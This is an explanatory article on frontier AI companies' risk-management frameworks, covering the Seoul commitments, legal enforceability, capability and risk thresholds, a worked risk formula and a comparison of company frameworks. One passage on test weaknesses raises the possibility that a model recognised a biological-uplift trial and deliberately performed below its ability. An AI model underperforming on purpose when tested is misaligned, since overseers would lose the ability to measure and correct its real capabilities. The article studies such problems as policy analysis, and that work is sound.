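# Corporate AI Risk-Management Frameworks and the Duty to Take Countermeasures

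## What is an AI risk-management framework, and in what sense does it oblige anyone to act?

An AI risk-management framework is a company's written policy on how it will find, judge and reduce severe risks from the advanced AI models it builds. Most of these policies also describe model abilities that call for stronger precautions or a halt.

OpenAI tested deep research, a model that searches the web and writes long reports, for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research nonprofit METR, includes OpenAI's finding that without safeguards the model was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI's policy called for stronger precautions when a model had that ability, so the company had to decide whether the policy obliged it to act on a result just short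 of that threshold.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and makes it available. American laws call it the developer. A framework is the provider's written risk-management policy, under any name. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. A countermeasure is any step that lowers a risk, from filtering a model's answers to halting development. Providers more often call it a "mitigation" or "safeguard". A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger countermeasures.

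A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model can lose that status without changing as the technology advances. Small differences in wording can change which models a framework covers. Meta published its framework in February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared every public version of these policies, found that Meta had replaced the file by late March without changing the version number. The new file omitted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so it no longer covered a model that equalled the frontier without exceeding it.

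### Four parts, repeated through a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, divides risk management into four parts: finding risks, judging them, reducing them and governing the process. It shows these as a cycle with governance at the centre.

Providers usually begin looking for risks with threat modelling, in which they trace a path from something the model can do to a harm. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. They give much less attention to risks that nobody has identified yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and most providers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

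To judge a risk, the provider tests the model and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. Ideally, those limits follow from a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the provider will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue for writing the tolerance down because a provider that doesn't still has one, but it is implicit in the choice of countermeasures, where outsiders can hardly examine it.

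Some countermeasures keep the model from getting out, mainly by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Others limit what people can do with a model once they have access, through filters, further training or monitoring of use. Where neither is enough, the provider may need positive evidence that the model is safe. The provider then has to reassess the remaining risk, called the residual risk. Governance covers who makes these decisions, who checks them and what outsiders are told.

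The cycle starts before the model is developed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends an assessment before development and monitoring during it, because a dangerous model can do harm if it leaks or is stolen, even if the company never meant to release it. Once a model is usable, the company's own staff may work with it for some time before the public does. Filters built for the public product may do little at that stage, so protection depends on security and internal monitoring. Before release, the company tests the model again with the countermeasures in place and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

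Risk management continues after a model is released. A model that gets new tools or further training may be able to do things that earlier tests did not reveal. Attackers also learn, and Stelling and colleagues point out that countermeasures may need updating even when the model has stayed the same.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September that year. Five weeks later the British government published *Emerging processes*, a list of nine practices for leading AI companies. It had asked these companies to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", had much the same structure as Anthropic's policy. A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific countermeasures at each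 one, and prepare to pause if those countermeasures were not ready. The government described the list as a potential menu, not policy "that must be enacted". OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu among them. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately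 reduced, and to explain how it would stay within them.

The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA. In extreme cases, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no countermeasure can bring its risks under the limits they have set. Because this covers development as well as release, a company that kept a dangerous model off the market but continued to build it would break the commitment.

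The deadline had an effect. According to the dates in Zhu's list, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Cohere and NVIDIA all published their first frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025. Together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver, that made twelve companies with frameworks. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026.

Four more companies had meanwhile joined the original 16, so a fair number of signatories are missing. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories with no framework at the end of 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine leading companies, shows similar gaps in July 2026. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still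 had no published framework, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, which are not signatories. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

### How frameworks differ from general risk standards

Risk management is much older than frontier AI and already had general standards. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, including how it handles risk. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, built on four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

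An organisation that follows these documents will assign responsibility, look for risks systematically, analyse them, decide what to do and keep records. But the documents don't set any test result at which it must act. NIST leaves the choice of risk tolerance to the user. Under the ISO standards, an organisation sets its own "risk criteria", which it uses to decide whether a risk matters. In principle, a provider could therefore go through every step, discover that its model helps novices make weapons, record the fact and accept the risk.

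A capability threshold is meant to prevent that by fixing the response before anyone knows the result. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the ISO standards and finds that thresholds serve the same function as risk criteria in the standards, except that reaching a threshold requires particular countermeasures. It also finds that providers often don't state what they mean by risk, why a threshold sits where it does, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity of harm. A framework may therefore set a clear threshold but give outsiders no way to tell whether it is in the right place. The standards have a settled vocabulary for these questions and decades of use in fields such as medical devices and aviation, but ISO reviews them only every five years and nobody wrote them with frontier models in mind.

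### Who can enforce the duty

A trigger obliges a company to act only if someone can hold the company to it. That depends on whether the obligation comes from the company's own policy, a public promise to governments, or a statute.

A company's own policy binds it internally, because its officers, chief executive and board can hold the organisation to it. The policy itself gives outsiders no right to demand anything. Staff can protest and journalists can write about the company, which puts some pressure on it if it needs to recruit researchers and keep regulators' trust. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the companies design the commitments, define the risks, select the criteria and then revise all of these on their own authority.

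Providers have mostly used that freedom to weaken commitments, remove them or move them out of the framework proper. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 substantive changes to existing ones, of which 230 (75%) were of these three kinds. Language models did much of the coding, using a codebook that Zhu wrote, and no second person coded independently, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The direction still looks solid, because the share stays between 67% and 78% when any one provider is left out.

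A company that breaks a public promise to governments may be embarrassed. The Seoul commitments are promises of this kind, as are those the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* describes the American promises as a stopgap that the companies intended to follow until regulation on the same issues came into force. A government can ask companies about their progress or publish the names of those that have not kept their promises, but it cannot fine them for a breach. The Seoul text contains no penalty, appoints no arbiter, and allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the changes in public. Zhipu could miss the deadline for its framework without breaking any law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*,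 welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

A statute lets a public authority punish violations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they comply.

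Both laws make use of the company's own document. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. Such a statute gives legal force to a document that the company still writes. How much force is uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it remains unclear what would count as a violation of a provider's own framework.

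Anthropic has drawn an unusually visible line between policy and statute. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presented a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy was to remain the company's "voluntary safety policy", even where it goes further than the law or differs from it. If that division holds, a commitment can gain or lose legal force by moving from one document to the other. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and did not mention the connection in its account of the changes.

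### Assessing, acting and achieving a result

What the company has undertaken to do matters just as much. Under a duty to assess, a provider must test its model and compare the results with the thresholds. Under a duty to act, it must take some step once it has the test results, such as adding a filter, tightening security or pausing. A duty to achieve a result is more demanding, because the provider must bring the risk below a stated level by whatever means it can find, and must stop if it finds none. Lawyers in continental Europe make a similar distinction between obligations of means and obligations of result.

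In the deep research case, OpenAI met any duty to assess by running the biological tests properly. If the model had crossed the threshold, new filters would have satisfied a simple duty to add safeguards, even if users soon found a way around them. A duty to achieve a result would have been harder to meet, because OpenAI would have breached it as soon as novices could get meaningful help despite the filters.

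All of these duties occur in the Seoul text. The companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, to follow explicit processes when a model reaches a threshold, and to keep risks below it or else not develop or deploy the model. But the last promise, which is the promise of a result, depends on the companies' own judgment, because they may go on "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If a company made an honest mistake in that assessment, the world would face an intolerable risk, yet the company could reasonably claim to have kept its promise. The British officials had suggested a partial remedy the year before, which was to make thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. That would expose a bad assessment, provided somebody outside the company had the information.

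Many frameworks also do not require action where it matters most. Stelling and colleagues found that most providers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. This wording commits a provider, at most, to considering those steps. A statute like SB 53 does not obviously change that. If the law requires a company to comply with its framework, and the framework commits it only to consider a pause, then on a plain reading the company complies by considering one.

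## How does a test result become a duty to act?

A test of an AI model produces a score, such as the share of hacking tasks the model completes. The score creates an obligation only if the company has decided in advance what score is too high and what it must do if a model reaches it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for writing such a rule, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues later used this method as the standard for scoring twelve frameworks.

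### From a risk tolerance to a trigger

The company first sets its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues want it to cover a fixed period, for example as the yearly probability of a given amount of damage. If the severity can't be quantified, the company can describe a scenario and set a maximum probability for it, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer a regulator to choose the figure through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets such a limit for aircraft, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until a regulator sets one for AI, they ask companies to set and document their own.

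A company can divide its overall risk tolerance among different risks. If it wants a strong coding model, it might allot most of the tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks, and it would then have to keep its other risks lower.

Next, the company models how harm would happen. It breaks a scenario into steps, such as a criminal group finding a weakness in a network, getting in and spreading malware, and estimates the probability of each step. Most of these estimates must come from experts. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which hacking tasks a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. The result of a test built from those tasks can be tied to a real-world risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score. No company can model every path to harm, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations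 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a few scenarios.

The company derives pairs of indicators from its risk model. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the AI model is, usually with a test score. A key control indicator measures how well a countermeasure works, for example by the number of conversations per month in which users get around the filters. Each pair forms an if-then rule: if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must reach a specified level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

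Any two of the tolerance, the level of danger and the strength of control determine the third. Once a company has chosen its tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum strength of control. If the company cannot reach that minimum, Campos and colleagues require it to pause development until it can. They expect this to happen, because few countermeasures exist against the gravest risks. A company will often have to work with the controls it has and limit what the model can do.

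Published frameworks fall far short of this. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve providers less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A numerical threshold alone does not solve the problem. In August 2025 xAI set a limit for biological and chemical risks that required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its numerical limits to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. Outsiders could in principle check whether xAI had kept to the limit, but not how much risk remained if it had.

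### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company's tolerance, T, is a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model brings about a mass-casualty attack. It believes that N = 200 would-be attackers will use the model in a year. Tests and expert judgment suggest that the model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in a million to 50 in a million, an increase of 0.000049. A safeguard stops a share b of the attackers from getting this help. The company stays within its tolerance if

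N × 0.000049 × (1 − b) ≤ T.

Without a safeguard, the left side is 200 × 0.000049 = 0.0098, almost ten times the tolerance. The safeguard may therefore let through only about a tenth of the attackers, so b must be about 90%. With 2,000 attackers, b must be about 99%.

| Would-be attackers | Increase in each one's chance of success | Share the safeguard must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0000049 | none |
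| 200 | 0.000049 | about 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.000049 | about 99% |
| 200 | 0.00049 | about 99% |

The company can also work backwards from its safeguard to the most help a model may give attackers. If its best filter stops only 80% of attackers, it must not release a model that adds more than 0.000025 to each attacker's chance of success, about half of what the model in the example adds.

Nobody measures these inputs well. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many people want to carry out such an attack, but the company probably does not. Experts have to estimate the increase in each attacker's chance of success, because there are hardly any past attacks to study. The company can hire people to attack its filters, but they may be more or less skilled than real attackers. The formula also treats all attackers as alike. If the filter mostly stops clumsy people who would have failed anyway,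 the risk falls by less than the share of attackers it stops.

Any of these estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of ten, and in the table an error that size is the difference between no duty and a duty to stop nine attackers in ten. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk within the tolerance. A company can follow the method faithfully and still end up with almost any duty, depending on its own estimates.

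### Thresholds on computing power, capability and risk

Most thresholds are based on something other than risk, because risk is so hard to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the three main types of threshold, which are based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the risk itself.

Before training begins, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and others can check the figure fairly easily. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pick out models for extra duties. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. Two models trained with the same amount can differ in ability, and the figure doesn't account for who will use them or what safeguards they have. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter, to decide which models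 need a closer look.

Capability is a better guide, and companies can test it. But a capability threshold leaves out how likely harm is, which depends on how many people want to cause it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm. This can make a threshold too strict, and it can unintentionally set thresholds for different dangers at very different levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that a company has trouble justifying a particular countermeasure when no concrete harm scenario connects it to the threshold. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in capability tests at all.

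A risk threshold addresses the harm directly. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Many industries use two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator using this approach must keep reducing the risk until further steps would cost grossly more than they are worth. The weakness of a risk threshold is that the company must estimate the risk before it can tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

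Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, use it to set a capability threshold, and then rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions. In the invented example, the risk from 200 attackers facing no safeguard would exceed the tolerance once the model added more than 0.000005 to each one's chance of success. The capability threshold would be the test score at which experts expect the model to give that much help. The company would then make the uncertain estimates once, before it has a finished product and more reason to want a particular answer.

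### Early warnings, safety margins and test intervals

Strong filters and better security take months to build, so a company that waits until a model crosses the threshold won't have them ready in time. An early-warning threshold is a lower score at which preparation must begin. Campos and colleagues propose that companies do most of the work even earlier, before the final training run. Companies can often predict a model's performance from the computing power they plan to use, and therefore which thresholds it will probably cross.

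A safety margin is the gap between the point where a company acts and the point where it believes the risk becomes unacceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires one. According to Ziosi and colleagues' summary, the margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and users who get around safeguards. They find that companies often leave out the margin.

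The right margin depends on how often the company tests. Suppose a model's score can rise by ten points between two tests. A warning five points below the threshold may be useless, because the model can pass both between tests. The company must either set the warning lower or test more often. Campos and colleagues want it to test whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a certain proportion, and also at fixed intervals to catch gains from new tools and better prompting.

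### Weak tests and the burden of proof

A margin helps only if the tests come reasonably close to measuring what the model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Performance improved by as much as 59% when testers let models process 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt on the smaller token budget might succeed on the larger one. If the framework does not specify the budget, the company can avoid triggering a duty by choosing a small one. Campos and colleagues recommend testing for the upper limit of the model's ability, with at least as much effort as real attackers would make.

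Even a thorough test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and performs below its ability. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility about Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with biological protocols. Participants' raw scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen beforehand as a signal. The newer Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. It may have recognised the trial and held back, or the difference may be noise, since the samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals. For the same reasons, the true figure for Opus 4.5 may have been 2 or higher.

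The effect of a weak test depends on how the rule treats doubt. Some rules require countermeasures only when tests show that the model is dangerous, so a company can proceed if a weak test finds nothing. Others require countermeasures as soon as the company can no longer rule the danger out. Because a weak test cannot rule it out, these rules give the company a reason to test well.

When a model fails an attack ten times out of ten, testers have not shown that it can succeed, but they have not ruled it out either. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about once in every eighteen such tests. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 5%. Anterola and colleagues list a rate below 5% for three models, although two of them had failed only ten times and the third fifteen times.

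Companies have sometimes acted without proof that a model was dangerous. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biological risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had done so. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had crossed a similar threshold.

A precautionary rule will impose expensive safeguards on some harmless models and block some useful answers. As models improve, companies will also find it harder to rule out any given danger, until nearly every new model triggers the rule. Capability test results will then matter much less than whether the safeguards are good enough. Companies will need positive evidence of safety, but in early 2025 Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could provide strong assurance for large language models.

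### Common thresholds for all companies

When each company chooses its own thresholds, the same ability can trigger a duty at one company and none at another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds, although governments made this a goal at the Seoul summit. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and tried to derive minimum versions that all three could adopt, with any company free to be stricter.

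They found the clearest mismatch in cybersecurity. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same danger, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but this result triggered nothing under Anthropic's framework.

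Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the attack within 100 million tokens, with higher thresholds for finding software flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to lie above zero. But with the kind of interval they choose, a single success always meets this condition, so it is important to fix the number of attempts beforehand. Two models had already passed the 100-million-token threshold when the paper appeared, so it would work more as a permanent requirement for leading models than as a warning.

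The paper also estimates the harm in money, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, much as in the worked example. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that basis, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total.

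These figures deserve little weight. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, so it would remain even for a model that never completed the simulated attack. Relying on the estimate would therefore mean requiring safeguards for models far below the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues instead base the threshold on the fact that no model had completed the attack before 2026, which is a firmer basis.

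The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are already fairly similar, since all three concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. Their upper thresholds are harder to compare, and Google DeepMind has no equivalent. Despite the agreement on lower thresholds, the paper proposes no common threshold for now, because it finds no test that covers the whole path to an attack, has been validated by several organisations, and still leaves models room to improve.

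An attacker has to get through several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If people already get through the planning stage half the time, a model that makes planning effortless can at most double the overall chance. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, while the main obstacles are still physical materials and laboratory skill. A useful threshold would have to be based on how much a model helps attackers overcome those obstacles. That is hard to estimate reliably because there are almost no past attacks to check an estimate against, and AI tools for laboratory work may already be lowering the obstacles.

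For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold that a company would cross if its models improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months. The figure is based on OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace, which would produce about the same extra progress if it lasted a year. Anterola and colleagues measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of that index, the company's best models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview appeared, about 2.7 times the earlier pace, so the model did not cross the proposed threshold.

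This rule is easy to check, but it can detect an acceleration only after the fact, when a still more capable model may already be doing the research. It is also deliberately lenient, because Anterola and colleagues looked for the least demanding standard that the companies' own wording already implied. No one could currently enforce their thresholds either, since even SB 53 requires a company to follow only its own framework.

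### The dispute over numerical tolerances

Critics of numerical tolerances doubt that anyone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, and the field has not agreed on what good risk modelling looks like. The cyber estimates above illustrate the difficulty, since Anterola and colleagues calculated the chance of completing a network attack in two ways and got 60% from one and about 8% from the other. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a precise score can hide this kind of uncertainty and give decision-makers false confidence.

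Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities accepted a yearly chance of 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office accepted only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. In the worked example, the British figure would require a safeguard that stops 99.99% of attackers instead of 90%. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the inputs are so uncertain that it can do this without obviously lying.

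Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that every release already implies a judgment about acceptable risk, and that setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. To limit bias in the estimates, they suggest involving outside assessors, or having separate experts estimate each step of an attack without judging the overall risk. A regulator could also check the results or make its own estimates.

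The reply gives a convincing reason to write the numbers down. A published estimate at least lets others see that a company assumed 200 attackers and ask what would follow if there were 2,000. But the reply does not show that the estimates are good enough to decide a release. Koessler and colleagues do not claim that they are, and for now they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Unless the framework gave the board or the regulator a veto, the company could then go ahead with the release.

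## What do the companies' frameworks commit them to do?

The leading frameworks all describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. They differ much more in what the company must do if a model has them, from halting development to publishing an analysis.

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. xAI issued its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

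OpenAI plans to change its approach again, announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to connect its safeguards across training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 thresholds to Astra, its newest model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's protections by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

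| Framework | Risks covered | Threshold | Action that follows | When it is due | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Four described abilities or uses | Maintain listed protections; publish Risk Reports | Continuously; reports every 3–6 months | Possible; promised only in certain competitive situations |
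| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025: High | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Security controls; safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Security during development; safeguards before release | Absent, but release must wait |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025: Critical | Same | Model creates a new kind of threat | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | During development | Promised |
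| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Residual risk above acceptable levels, judged with the help of risk tiers | Further countermeasures | Before release | No explicit promise |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | High: release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Critical: development could, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | High: before release. Critical: also before further development | Conditional: development continues only if risks are acceptable |
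| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alerts | A response plan and a safety case | Before release; for some risks, before large-scale internal use | Possible |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Limits on test results, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Safeguards that keep the model within the limit | Before release | No promise for development; xAI would shut down a running system in an emergency |

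### OpenAI promises a result and leaves the method open

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is useful because a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold if OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen, or carries out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help.

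When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. If the model's High capability is in hacking, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is the security controls.

This is a duty to achieve a result, because OpenAI may not release the model until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk. But the company never defines that word. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a site that follows AI companies' safety work, objects that the standard "doesn't really say anything", since the same requirement could be set at any level of danger. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI warns that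 they are not a definitive checklist.

Sam Coggins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025). They examined whether each part of the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release very dangerous models.

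The title is accurate if a "practice" means a particular countermeasure. OpenAI could drop any filter or monitor that the framework mentions and still comply, as long as it judged the remaining safeguards sufficient. But the framework does require OpenAI to assess its safeguards. Releasing a High model without any such assessment would be a clear breach, and an employee who knew about it could point to the sentence that was violated. It would be far harder to call a careless or wishful assessment a breach.

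At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this allows development to resume once the company has specified the safeguards, whether or not they work. But another passage requires sufficient safeguards during development, so OpenAI probably intends the stricter reading, that the safeguards must work before development resumes.

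OpenAI did not define the standard for Critical safeguards in 2025, and expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI therefore had to define Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them.

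The order to halt also appears only in the voluntary document. Under SB 53, OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical description nearly word for word but omits the order to halt. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels until further countermeasures have reduced it. OpenAI may approve continued development where the residual risk is acceptable. A reader can infer that development should otherwise stop, but OpenAI does not state this in the framework. Judging by the texts alone, a state official could more easily enforce the delay to a release than the halt to development, although OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices.

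In other ways the legal document is broader. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, well below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 when it dropped the persuasion category. But the manipulation tier is exploratory, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before release.

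### Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's first framework labeled models at the critical threshold "Stop" and those at the high threshold "Do not release". Version 2 replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta records both changes in its changelog and explains there that it may now proceed at any threshold once it has validated sufficient countermeasures.

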